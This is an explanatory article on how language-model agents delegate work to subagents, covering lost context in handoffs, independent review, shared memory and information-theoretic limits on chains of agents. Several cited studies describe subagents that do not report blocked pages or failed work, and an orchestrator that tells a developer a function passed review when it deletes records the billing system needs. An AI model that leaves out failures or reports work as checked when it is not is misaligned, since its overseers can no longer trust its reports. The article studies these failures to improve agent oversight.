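# Deliberation and independent review when language model agents delegate work

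## What does delegating to another agent involve?

When a language model agent delegates, it gives part of its task to another agent, which works on that part separately and sends back a result. Programmers encounter delegation mostly in coding tools. Willison (2026) noted in a blog post that these tools now widely support it, and linked to the documentation of several. AI research assistants that search the web also use it. Delegation lets a system take on work that would overload a single agent. However, no single agent then has all the evidence, so the quality of the joint result depends on what the agents send each other and how well any of them can check the others.

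### Agents, contexts and harnesses

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as a function from a context *c* to an output *y*. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output, including the user's messages, standing instructions, the contents of opened files and the results of earlier steps. The model retains nothing between calls, so whatever influences its output must come from the context or from training, and training hardly ever covers a user's wishes about a particular piece of software.

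An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can use tools, see the results and continue. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes out a reasoning step and calls a tool, for instance to run a test or open a web page. The tool's output is added to the context, so the model can use it in the next reasoning step. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete or cannot proceed. A session is one continuous run of this loop, with its own accumulating context, and its trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results.

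The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, manages the context and decides when to accept the work as finished. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and uses the formula "agent = model + harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the same division in Anthropic's documentation, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Harnesses differ greatly in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven, has about 100 lines of code, gives the model only a command line and cannot start a second agent. Claude Code has 43 tools and can start agents that start further agents.

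Harnesses also have to handle contexts that grow too long. They commonly use compaction, which replaces the older part of a session's history with a summary. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the summary omits a constraint the user gave early on, later reasoning builds on it without any sign that something is missing.

### One subtask, step by step

Suppose a developer is working with an agent on a company's customer database. Early on, the developer mentions that when two records belong to the same customer, the older one must be kept because the billing system refers to it by number. An hour later, after the agent has opened several dozen files, the developer asks for one agent to write a function that removes duplicate records and another to check it. The agent in the conversation is now an orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. An agent that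 carries out an assigned part in its own session is a subagent.

The orchestrator begins by writing instructions. In Claude Code it does so by calling a tool. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the text of that call is the only content the orchestrator passes to the subagent, so it must include any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. Here the orchestrator asks for a function that removes duplicate customer records, matching them by email address, with tests, in a given file. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The orchestrator's instructions could meet all four requirements and still leave out the rule about older records, because none of the requirements tells the orchestrator to check the conversation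 for it.

The harness then opens a fresh session, a new run without the history of the earlier one. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with its own system prompt (standing instructions that come before any message), the orchestrator's task message, the project's instruction files and usually a snapshot of the state of the code repository. It does not get the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. The developer mentioned the rule about older records only in conversation. If the rule had been in a project instruction file, it would probably have reached the subagent.

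Next, the subagent opens the database definition and finds that every record includes the date of its last update. It decides to keep the more recently updated of two duplicates, as many programmers would. It then writes and runs tests for this behaviour, and they pass.

Finally, the subagent reports in a message that the function is in place, that it matches on email address, and that all tests pass. Only this message enters the orchestrator's context. Claude Code keeps the trajectory, including the subagent's choice between the older and the newer record, in a separate file, which it deletes after 30 days by default.

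The orchestrator starts a second subagent as a reviewer, an agent that checks work it did not produce in its own session. It gives the reviewer the file and the same short description of what the function should do. The reviewer correctly reports that the function treats upper-case and lower-case versions of an address as different customers, but it finds no other bugs. The orchestrator has the bug fixed and tells the developer that the function is ready and has passed review. When the company runs the function, it deletes records that the billing system depends on. Both subagents followed their instructions, and the requirement was in the orchestrator's context the whole time, unless compaction had removed it.

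When one agent passes a task or a result to another, usually as a short text, that is a handoff. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its toolkit for building agents, uses the word more narrowly, for a transfer in which the new agent takes over the conversation and by default sees all of its history. For example, a customer-service agent might pass a caller to an agent that handles refunds. The customer-database case is closer to what OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* calls using agents as tools, where the main agent calls on specialists but stays responsible for the final answer.

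### Fresh subagents and forks

A subagent need not start fresh. A fork is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far and continues from there. The two compare as follows in Claude Code:

| | Fresh subagent | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | Absent; a task message takes its place | Inherited in full |
| System prompt | Its own | The parent's |
| Model | The parent's by default, or another | The parent's |
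| Tools | A reduced or chosen set | The parent's exact set |
| What returns to the parent | The final message | The final message |

If the orchestrator had forked itself to write the function, the fork's context would have included the remark about older records, along with an hour of other material. Anthropic recommends forks when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful. A fork can also be cheaper for such tasks because the service can reuse its earlier processing of the shared text.

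Inheriting the parent's whole conversation also has drawbacks. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, describes the problem of stale state, where a child agent takes the wrong action because it relies on a conclusion that the parent has since replaced, even though the correct evidence is also available to it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls a fork the right mechanism for continuing a line of reasoning elsewhere and the wrong one for checking it. Recent versions of Claude Code can start forks without a request from the user, so users may not notice that they are using one. Soldani warns that a developer who asks for a check may get one from a copy of the conversation that produced the work.

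### Reasons to delegate

Developers of these tools present delegation mainly as a way to limit the length of the context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for users of its coding agent Codex, distinguishes "context pollution", in which intermediate output such as test logs buries useful information, from "context rot", in which a model performs worse as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. Subagents keep intermediate output in their own sessions and return summaries.

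*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) illustrates the point with a request for the release years of five books. A single agent searches for each title in turn and keeps the retrieved web pages in one context, so it answers the question about the fifth book with pages about the other four still present. An orchestrator can give each book to a separate subagent, whose context contains only the pages for that book. This also saves computation, because a model does more work to relate the parts of its context to one another as the context gets longer.

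Subagents can also run in parallel, so independent subtasks take only as long as the slowest one, whereas a single agent would have to do them one after another. Parallel work suits reading better than writing. OpenAI suggests parallel agents for exploration, testing and summarising, and advises more care when several agents edit code at once, because their changes can conflict.

Another reason to delegate is to give an agent specialised instructions. A subagent for database migrations can have detailed guidance that would only be a distraction in the main conversation. It can also run on a cheaper model or with fewer tools. For example, a reviewer that can only read and search files cannot change the code it reviews.

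Delegation can also provide a second opinion. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends having a subagent review finished work because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, contrasts asking the agent that made a change whether it missed anything with saving the changed lines to a file and having a fresh session examine them. The original agent still has its earlier choices and their justifications in context, so it can easily go on agreeing with them.

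These benefits come with overhead. Every subagent makes its own model calls, and a subagent that starts fresh may first have to gather background that the orchestrator already had. Anthropic advises against delegating small tasks, edits to the same file, and sequences in which each step needs the full output of the previous one.

### Context for the worker, distance for the reviewer

Deliberation is the weighing of evidence, alternatives and objections before settling on an answer. When one agent does a whole task, its deliberation stays in its context, at least until compaction, and the agent can return to it in later steps. When a subagent does the work, the orchestrator does not receive the trajectory containing the deliberation. The agent that wrote the customer-database function weighed the two records against each other, but its final message did not mention the choice. If it had, the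 orchestrator would have had both the choice and the developer's rule in one context, and a fair chance of noticing the conflict.

One response is to give the workers much more context. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that agents should share full traces of their work, not just individual messages. In Yan's example, an orchestrator splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that does not move like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine the two. Yan argued that copying the user's original request into every set of instructions would not be enough, because real conversations run over many turns and any detail in them can change how an agent should read its subtask. The developer's remark about billing is one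 such detail. Yan added that even agents with the same history make unstated decisions as they act, and that these decisions clash if neither agent can see what the other is doing. Yan therefore preferred a single agent by default.

Review, by contrast, benefits from sharing less context. A review is independent when the author's reasoning, claims or particular blind spots do not shape its verdict. A reviewer that reads the author's full trajectory sees a justification for every choice, including the mistaken ones. Ten months after the first essay, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition's review agent worked best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand. Yan attributes this partly to the short context, which helps the model notice subtle problems, and partly to the reviewer having to reason backwards from the code. The reviewer can then question something the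 author accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure design.

The two pieces of advice are compatible, since the first concerns workers and the second reviewers, but a reviewer with a completely clean context also lacks the requirements. Yan's arrangement partly addresses this by having the coding agent filter the reviewer's findings against the user's instructions. The filter can remove findings that contradict what the user wanted, but it cannot add findings that the reviewer had no basis for making. In the customer-database case, the coding agent lacked the rule as well.

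Giving the reviewer the requirements without the author's reasoning seems natural, but someone has to separate the two. For example, "the older record must survive" is a requirement, whereas "the newer record is more likely to be accurate" is an argument for a choice already made. The orchestrator usually does the sorting, and its omission caused the problem. Experiments could partly settle how much a reviewer should see.

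A fresh session does not guarantee independence either. Soldani notes that a fresh subagent normally reads the same project instructions as the session it is checking and runs on the same model by default, so the two may share errors that come from the instructions or the model. Yan is less worried about sharing a model, arguing that any bias common to two agents must come from training, which is now of high quality. This argument rests more on an assumption about training than on evidence from reviews.

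The UT Austin slides offer a rule for deciding whether a second agent is worth its price. Delegate the check if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the second agent makes an independent find, *L* the cost of missing the problem and *C* the cost of the review. If the second agent sees the same account and does the same work as the first, *p* approaches zero. In the customer-database case *L* is large, and a stronger reviewer would do little to raise *p* as long as it had only the function and the short description to go on. One more sentence in its instructions would raise *p* a great deal. So might new evidence, meaning information from outside the existing context, such as a test result or a retrieved document: a reviewer that searched the repository for other uses of the customer table could come across the billing code and see that it refers to the older records by number.

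## What gets lost when a subtask is handed over?

In the customer-database case, the rule about older records never reached the subagents, and the first subagent's choice between two records never reached the orchestrator. Tests of real systems also show information being lost in both directions, as well as instructions that contain false details and correct results that the orchestrator ignores. Developers try to prevent these losses with fuller messages and with shared memory, which is text stored outside any single session so that several agents can read it. So far, there is much stronger evidence that the losses occur than that these remedies prevent them.

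### A test with short factual questions

*Lost in Delegation* (November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Stojanovska and colleagues gave agents lists of independent questions and compared a single agent that looked up every answer with an orchestrator that passed the questions to subagents. Depending on which of the four datasets it came from, a list covered the release years of five books, the ages of the laureates in one Nobel Prize category and year, the GDP growth rates of four countries in a given year, or the launch years of four products that had won a design award.

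Each dataset had an older and a newer part. The older facts dated from 2014 to 2021, so the models could have learned them in training. The newer facts dated from 2025 and 2026 and came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the points at which their training data ends. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all from 2025. Each worked in four set-ups:

- No tools: the model answered from memory.
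- Single agent: one agent searched the web, opened pages and answered.
- Forced delegation: an orchestrator had to pass each question to a subagent that could search.
- Optional delegation: the orchestrator could either answer a question from memory or pass it on.

In both delegation set-ups, the orchestrator could not search. It ran on the same model as its subagents and received only their final answers. For a list of *n* questions, the single agent could make 2*n* searches and open 3*n* pages. The orchestrator could call subagents 2*n* times, and in each call the subagent could make two searches and open three pages. The delegated set-ups could therefore do twice as much searching.

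The table gives the share of facts that each set-up got right, averaged over models and datasets.

| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of 32 comparisons, better in 10 and equally well in one. Optional delegation did worse in 22, better in seven and equally well in three. Each set of 32 covers every combination of four models, four datasets and two periods.

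The averages hide large differences between models. On 2025 GDP figures, GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On 2019 figures, it scored at least 0.97 in all three set-ups. Qwen3-30B did better with forced delegation than alone in six of its eight comparisons. Some comparisons used few prompts, such as the 12 on recent Nobel Prizes, but GPT-5's drop on GDP is far too large to be sampling error.

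### False details in the instructions

Delegation did more harm with new facts than with old ones, even though the subagents could search the web for both. The orchestrators' instructions partly explain this. Stojanovska and colleagues used another model to compare those instructions with the original requests, and found that orchestrators often added details of their own. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was, such as a novel, for up to 98% of the older books.

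Such additions can help. One orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which led the subagent to the right book. But the orchestrator has to take these details from memory, which doesn't cover books published after its training. When GPT-5 specified the kind of work under forced delegation, it was right for 93% of the older books and 6% of the newer ones.

One of the newer books was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the most notable film or short film with that title. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as the final answer. In another case, the orchestrator described the 2026 book *The Night We Met* as a song by Lord Huron. The subagent correctly reported that the song came out in 2015, so a reviewer that compared this answer with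 the subagent's instructions would have found nothing wrong.

Single agents also put wrong guesses into their searches, but they still have the user's whole list in context when the results come back, so they are more likely to notice a wrong guess.

### Failures that nobody reports

Many websites block automated visitors. In the single-agent runs, 13% of attempts to open a page ended in a "forbidden" error, compared with 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the error and can try a different site, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it. In one GDP task, the orchestrator told a subagent to take its figure from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent, which did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

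On facts where an agent hit this error, single agents still got about 73% of the answers right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The comparison is only approximate, because the errors may have affected different facts in each set-up.

Coding agents have similar trouble. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes cases in which a subagent fails to finish its part and the main agent doesn't retry, give the work to another subagent or do it itself. The main agent can also misjudge how much time its subagents have. In one example, it assumed that a subagent could run for two hours when the whole task had a 40-minute limit.

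### Correct answers overruled, and crowded requests

An orchestrator may reject a subagent's answer even when it is correct and complete. A gpt-oss-120b subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator remembered 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong. It had not seen the pages the subagent had read, so it had only the date to weigh against its own memory.

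Orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, so this failure explains little of the overall drop. More often, they sent the same question out again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. This mostly wasted computation.

Orchestrators also sometimes put several questions into one request. gpt-oss-120b did this in 2.7% of requests under forced delegation and 4.5% under optional delegation. One subagent received five book titles at once, but only the two searches and three page visits intended for a single title.

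When delegation was optional, the orchestrator answered 21% of the questions itself, which added another source of error. For example, gpt-oss-120b dated *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 from memory, but retrieved the correct year, 2018, when it was forced to delegate.

### Attempted repairs and the limits of the test

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of the problems by changing the agents' instructions. First, they told subagents to report the address of any page they could not open. On the GDP questions for 2025, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation. Both results were still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 under forced delegation and from 0.70 to 0.62 under optional delegation. Either unreported errors cause only a small part of the loss, or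 the orchestrators made poor use of the reports.

The other repair was an instruction not to repeat a search in different words. Agents often did this, for example by searching "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". The instruction lowered the share of such repeats from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen3-30B but raised it from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

The other failures are harder to fix with a simple rule. An orchestrator that never added details would have avoided the film mistake, but also left out the author who helped to identify *Sebring*. One that always accepted its subagents' answers would have kept the correct date for *A Gathering of Shadows* along with any errors they made.

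The test favored single agents in some ways. Each list had at most five short questions, so a single agent's context barely filled, and relief from long contexts is the main reason to delegate. Unlike many real orchestrators, this one could not search, so it had no way to find out what *The Calamity Club* was before it wrote the instructions. The subagents' system prompt also included an instruction to use their tools "judiciously" and only when unsure, which may have encouraged guessing. The results are therefore good evidence about how handoffs fail, but weaker evidence about whether delegation is worthwhile in general.

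### Losses in larger projects

Larger projects give the orchestrator more to pass on. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and then gave the programming to a subagent, which saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. Most lost context is hard to measure, so the researchers looked for one detail that a program can easily check. Some of the finished agents had to read attached documents, whose contents arrived in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator's system prompt always included this field name.

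One project's task was to check contracts against a policy. The orchestrator, running on Claude Opus 4.8, told the subagent only that the document's text was "whatever is in the input", without naming the field that held it. The subagent guessed three other field names, and the finished agent never received the contracts. The field name was omitted in this way in 29 of 292 projects, all of them among the 126 that involved attachments. Most of the 29 were contract-checking projects. Contract-checking projects that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44.

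Stronger models mostly avoided the problem. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed on the name in all 18 of their projects with attachments, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four of 18 and gpt-oss-120b lost it in eight. The strongest models may still have lost other details, such as business rules, whose omission is harder to spot in the code.

*PerspectiveGap* is a harder test of the instructions themselves. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models a list of roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and a shuffled set of pieces of information. The models had to give each role exactly the pieces it needed. One piece in each set was advice on writing instructions, which might help the orchestrator but no subagent. A single missing or superfluous piece made the whole attempt a failure. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.0% of its attempts, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 35.7%, and the average model in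 17.2%.

The models often left out background that several roles needed. They omitted it for workers in 12% to 39% of cases and for reviewers in 17% to 45%, depending on how the roles were arranged. In nine of the ten arrangements, they omitted it more often for reviewers than for workers. The customer-database reviewer lacked this sort of background. Sun and colleagues scored only the instructions and did not run any subagents, so their results do not show how many of these omissions would have led to bad work.

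A handoff can also mention a constraint and still weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways this happens. A shorter summary may turn an order to stop into a caveat. An agent that passes on an unresolved approval may turn a specific duty into an optional check. Repeated agreement can hide an objection, so the next agent reads of a consensus that never existed. These losses are harder to spot than a missing field name because the handoff still mentions the topic.

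### Fuller instructions and structured reports

The most direct remedy is to put more into the messages. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the programming subagent the technical specification as a file, so the orchestrator doesn't have to restate it. This preserves the exact wording but takes up some of the subagent's context. It works only for information that someone has already written down and recognised as important. Three of the models never failed to read the attachments in harnesses where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code. Those harnesses had no handoff at this point, so the result does not show how well a file would work between two agents.

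Several recent systems prescribe what a subagent must report when it finishes or stops work. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report typically includes a short summary, any relevant files, and error messages or logs if the work failed. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) marks each subtask as resolved or unresolved and adds references to the evidence. If time runs out, the report also lists the remaining gaps. In *RobotUse* (2026), a system for controlling robots, the report must include the outcome and the reason for it, a current image of the scene, any revisions and any unresolved issues.

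*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) preserves more evidence by requiring subagents to quote the relevant tool output word for word, without adding conclusions. Subagents can also ask for a different task or for more resources before they run out. With such a report, the orchestrator that doubted the date of *A Gathering of Shadows* could have compared its memory with the wording of a source. The subagent looking for a film called *The Calamity Club* could have asked whether the orchestrator meant the novel.

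Longer reports use up context that delegation is meant to save, and including the full trajectory in every report would leave little of that saving. A report form also relies on the subagent recognising what belongs in it. In the customer-database case, the subagent might have listed its choice of the newer record as a decision, or it might equally have treated the choice as routine.

There is little evidence on how much these forms help. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra correctly answered 80% of questions on the first attempt in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The best other harness that Ruan and colleagues tested with that model scored 66%. But AOrchestra also chooses the tools and model for each subagent, so we can't attribute the difference to its reports. The closest thing to a direct test is still the instruction to report inaccessible pages, which helped GPT-5 and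 hurt gpt-oss-120b.

### Common files and notes

Agents can also write what they learn where all of them can read it. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planned trips subject to many constraints. The agents recorded facts in a shared notebook and read it before proposing anything. The notebook reduced errors involving invented details by 18%. The notebook and an orchestrator that steered the discussion together raised the share of acceptable plans to 25%, from 7.5% for a single agent.

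Agents could add entries to this notebook but could not change or delete them. Meiklejohn argues that this is why it needed so little coordination, citing a theorem from distributed computing that programs can reach a consistent result without coordinating if and only if they never retract information. But a wrong entry stays in the notebook, and if a later entry contradicts it, each reader has to work out which one to believe.

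A much larger collection of notes came from a project in mathematical physics. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had agents translate a theorem and its proof into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of an argument. The theorem concerns when two sets of matrices describe the same family of quantum states. The work ran from February to June 2026 on several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the core of the result is about 62,000 lines of code. No single context could hold the source papers, the code and the plan at once.

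By the end, the project had about 450 memory files. Some 80 recorded progress, 60 held plans and search results, and 15 listed errors and counterexamples. Most served as an archive that agents could search by file name or keyword. Up to ten were pinned, meaning every agent was told to consult them at the start of a session. The pinned files held lasting guidance, such as writing conventions and proof techniques, while notes on current progress stayed in the archive.

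The files also improved individual handoffs, because the orchestrator could attach them to a subagent's instructions. Before a difficult proof, a cheap subagent searched the library of formal mathematics and wrote a memo with the exact statements of useful results. The orchestrator read the memo and, if the approach looked feasible, gave it to a more expensive subagent, which wrote the proof. The second subagent thus received the first one's findings verbatim, whereas the orchestrator in the contract-checking project had passed on only its own paraphrase.

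This system takes work to maintain. Agents periodically condensed session notes into general lessons, usually at the human supervisor's request, and every pinned file takes up space in each new session. Lu and colleagues say that without the memory, agents would have had to investigate every dead end again. That is plausible, but one project isn't enough to measure how much work the files saved.

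### Forks and stores of originals

With a fork, the orchestrator does not have to choose what to pass on, but it also passes on irrelevant and outdated material. Only the fork's final message comes back, so information can still be lost on the way back. Soldani adds that while automatic forking is on in Claude Code, the main agent in an interactive session cannot wait for a subagent it has started, and gets the report in a later turn.

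Some evidence suggests that agents need less of the earlier conversation than one might expect. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) examines agents that build large pieces of software. In one experiment, the researchers cleared a single agent's context every three hours and let it continue from the code it had written. After each reset, the agent read the notes and the manual, ran checks, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The fresh sessions progressed faster at first than sessions that resumed with their history, but the two usually ended up close together.

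The researchers also started a new session with subagents from the same code. It improved sooner than the single agent whose context had been cleared. At equal cost, the two finished with about the same results using GPT-5.6 Sol, and the session with subagents finished about 1.5 points lower using GPT-6.1 Sol. In these projects, the code and the notes seem to have preserved most of what a new session needed. Clearing the context would have erased a requirement that existed only in the conversation, like the rule about older records.

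*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes lossless context management, which stores every message and tool result of a session unchanged in a database outside the model's context. The harness still compacts the context when it is full, but it gives each summary identifiers that link to the originals. An agent can search the originals for a word or phrase, but only subagents can open the full text behind a summary, because the old messages could otherwise fill the main agent's context.

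This means that the main agent has to delegate to reread its own history, and it gets back another short report. The originals are safe, but the agent must suspect that a summary has left something out before it looks for them, and Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that it will. But the store keeps only a description and the location of very large files, so if someone edits one, the earlier version is lost unless another system has kept it.

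Summaries take about 25 seconds to write, usually in the background, and each rereading requires another subagent. A coding agent with this kind of memory, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 74.8 on OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts, while Claude Code scored 70.3. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute the advantage to a tool that processes many items in parallel outside the main context, so the comparison hardly tests whether agents find an old message when they need it.

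### How errors spread through shared memory

A mistake in a pinned file reaches every agent that consults it, including agents working on unrelated subtasks, whereas a mistake in one session's context affects other agents only if a message or file carries it to them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists several ways shared memories go wrong. Agents may keep using outdated facts, contradictory entries may persist, and the origin of an entry may be lost. The system it describes records where each entry came from and marks outdated entries as inactive. This helps once an error has been exposed, but recording an entry's origin doesn't ensure that the entry is true.

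Agents can also pick up habits from memory that nobody wrote down as advice. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) studied agents whose evaluator preferred long answers. The records of their work reflected this preference, and later agents that drew on the records picked it up, even when the records were condensed into memory perfectly. A bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, which suggests that some biases spread much more easily than others.

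*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, cites Liu's work as showing that no level of contamination is safe. This overstates the finding, since the lowest level at which Liu reports an effect is 20%. The survey also cites evidence that harmful content spreads more readily between agents that share a memory than between agents with separate memories.

Early in the physics project, the agents assumed that the matrices satisfied two normalisation conditions at once. In general they can satisfy either condition, but not both. The assumption made the theorem easier to prove, and Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid for the narrower case. The agents then built many further results on this shared mistake. Lu and colleagues do not trace the assumption to the memory files, and it could have spread through the code alone.

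The human supervisor found the problem by reviewing the project's blueprint, a readable account of the formal proof. Review agents helped by comparing the blueprint with the published papers. Each of six review rounds found between 10 and 30 issues. The agents then reorganised the proofs themselves, and the memory files carried the corrected conventions into later sessions. A reviewer that relied only on the project's code and notes would have had much less reason to question the assumption.

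## Can a chain of agents know more than one agent with the same evidence?

The failures described so far arose with particular models and instructions, and better ones might avoid them. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) examines which limits would remain if the final decision maker reasoned perfectly. The first version, from March 2026, proves that no network of agents can beat an ideal decision maker who sees the same evidence. A network can do better only by bringing in new evidence. However, the proof compares the network with an ideal reasoner, and a single language model can fall well short of one.

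### The delegated decision model

Let *Y* be the unknown fact that the right decision depends on, such as whether a piece of code has a bug. The shared evidence *H* is everything in the common context, such as the code and its requirements. Agent *i* may also obtain private new evidence *Z*ᵢ, perhaps by running a test. It then writes a message *M*ᵢ, which can depend only on its own context and on random choices. The last agent makes a decision from whatever has reached it, and a loss function assigns a loss to each combination of decision and value of *Y*. For example, the loss might be 100 for releasing faulty code and 5 for delaying sound code.

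Chains, debates and orchestrators with subagents all fit this description, since they differ only in which agent reads what.

The ideal decision maker knows all the relevant probabilities and can calculate without limit. *R*(*X*) is the lowest expected loss this decision maker can reach after seeing *X*. More evidence never raises *R*, because the decision maker can always ignore it.

### A ceiling without new evidence

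Suppose that no agent obtains new evidence. Then, for every possible network,

expected loss of the network ≥ *R*(*H*).

The proof uses simulation. The network's decision depends only on *H* and on random choices that carry no information about *Y*, so a decision maker who has *H* could simulate each agent in turn, make the same kind of random choices, and reach each decision with the same probability as the network. The ideal decision maker can therefore do at least as well as the network, and may do better.

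If the agents obtain new evidence, the bound becomes *R*(*H*, *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ). The network can then do better than a single agent that sees only *H*, but still no better than one that sees all the evidence.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a similar argument for one agent with the full context *C* and a team whose members work from messages *M* based on *C*. They start from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory:

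*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Here *I*(*Y*; *X*), the mutual information, measures in bits how much *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Processing *C* into a message can preserve or lose information about *Y*, but cannot add any.

When agents hold different evidence, a piece that looks worthless by itself can be decisive in combination with the others. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with three random bits, which we can picture as coin flips. Each of three agents sees one flip, and *Y* is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the flips tells an agent nothing about *Y*, but knowing all three settles it. Similarly, only someone who knew both the developer's rule and the subagent's choice could see the customer-database bug.

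### What a message costs

Ao and colleagues use logarithmic loss to measure how much is lost through a message. The decision maker gives a probability for each possible value of *Y*, and the loss is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability given to the true value. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half and 2 bits for one quarter, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The best strategy is to give the true probabilities in light of the evidence. The expected loss then equals the remaining uncertainty about *Y*, called conditional entropy.

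Now suppose the decision maker receives only a message *M* that an agent has written from *H*. The added loss is

*R*(*M*) − *R*(*H*) = *I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*).

The right-hand side is the information about *Y* that *H* would still provide to someone who had already read *M*. *M* adds nothing for a reader who already has *H*, so *R*(*H*) = *R*(*H*, *M*). The two sides are therefore equal, because information theory defines *I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*) as the difference between *R*(*M*) and *R*(*H*, *M*).

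A message can be far shorter than the evidence without making the reader's decision any worse, as long as it keeps everything relevant to *Y*. If the reader has only that one question to decide, a list of the correct probabilities for each possible answer is enough.

In a chain, the first agent reads *H* and writes *M*₁, the second reads only *M*₁ and writes *M*₂, and so on. If we write *M*₀ for *H*, the total added loss after *k* messages is

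*R*(*M*ₖ) − *R*(*H*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*ₖ₋₁ | *M*ₖ).

Each term is the loss from one handoff, and none can be negative. A later agent therefore cannot restore what an earlier one left out, unless it has other access to the evidence. But any term can be zero, so the formula does not imply that long chains lose a lot.

### An example with three agents

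Suppose half of all code submissions have a bug. The first agent examines a submission and gives a verdict that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a bug. A second agent summarises the verdict but reverses it by mistake 10% of the time. A third agent summarises that summary and also reverses the verdict it was given by mistake 10% of the time.

The first summary is right if the original verdict was right and the summary preserved it, or if the verdict was wrong and the summary reversed it. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the second summary, the same calculation gives 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. At accuracy *p*, the remaining uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

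| What the reader sees | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Cost of the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdict | 90% | 0.469 bits | – |
| First summary | 82% | 0.680 bits | 0.211 bits |
| Second summary | 75.6% | 0.802 bits | 0.122 bits |

Before anyone looks at the code, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the original verdict supplies 0.531 bits. The two handoffs lose 0.333 bits of that, or about 63%. The second handoff loses less than the first only because less information remains. After *k* summaries the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8ᵏ, so each summary removes a fifth of the remaining advantage over guessing. Five summaries would reduce accuracy to 63%.

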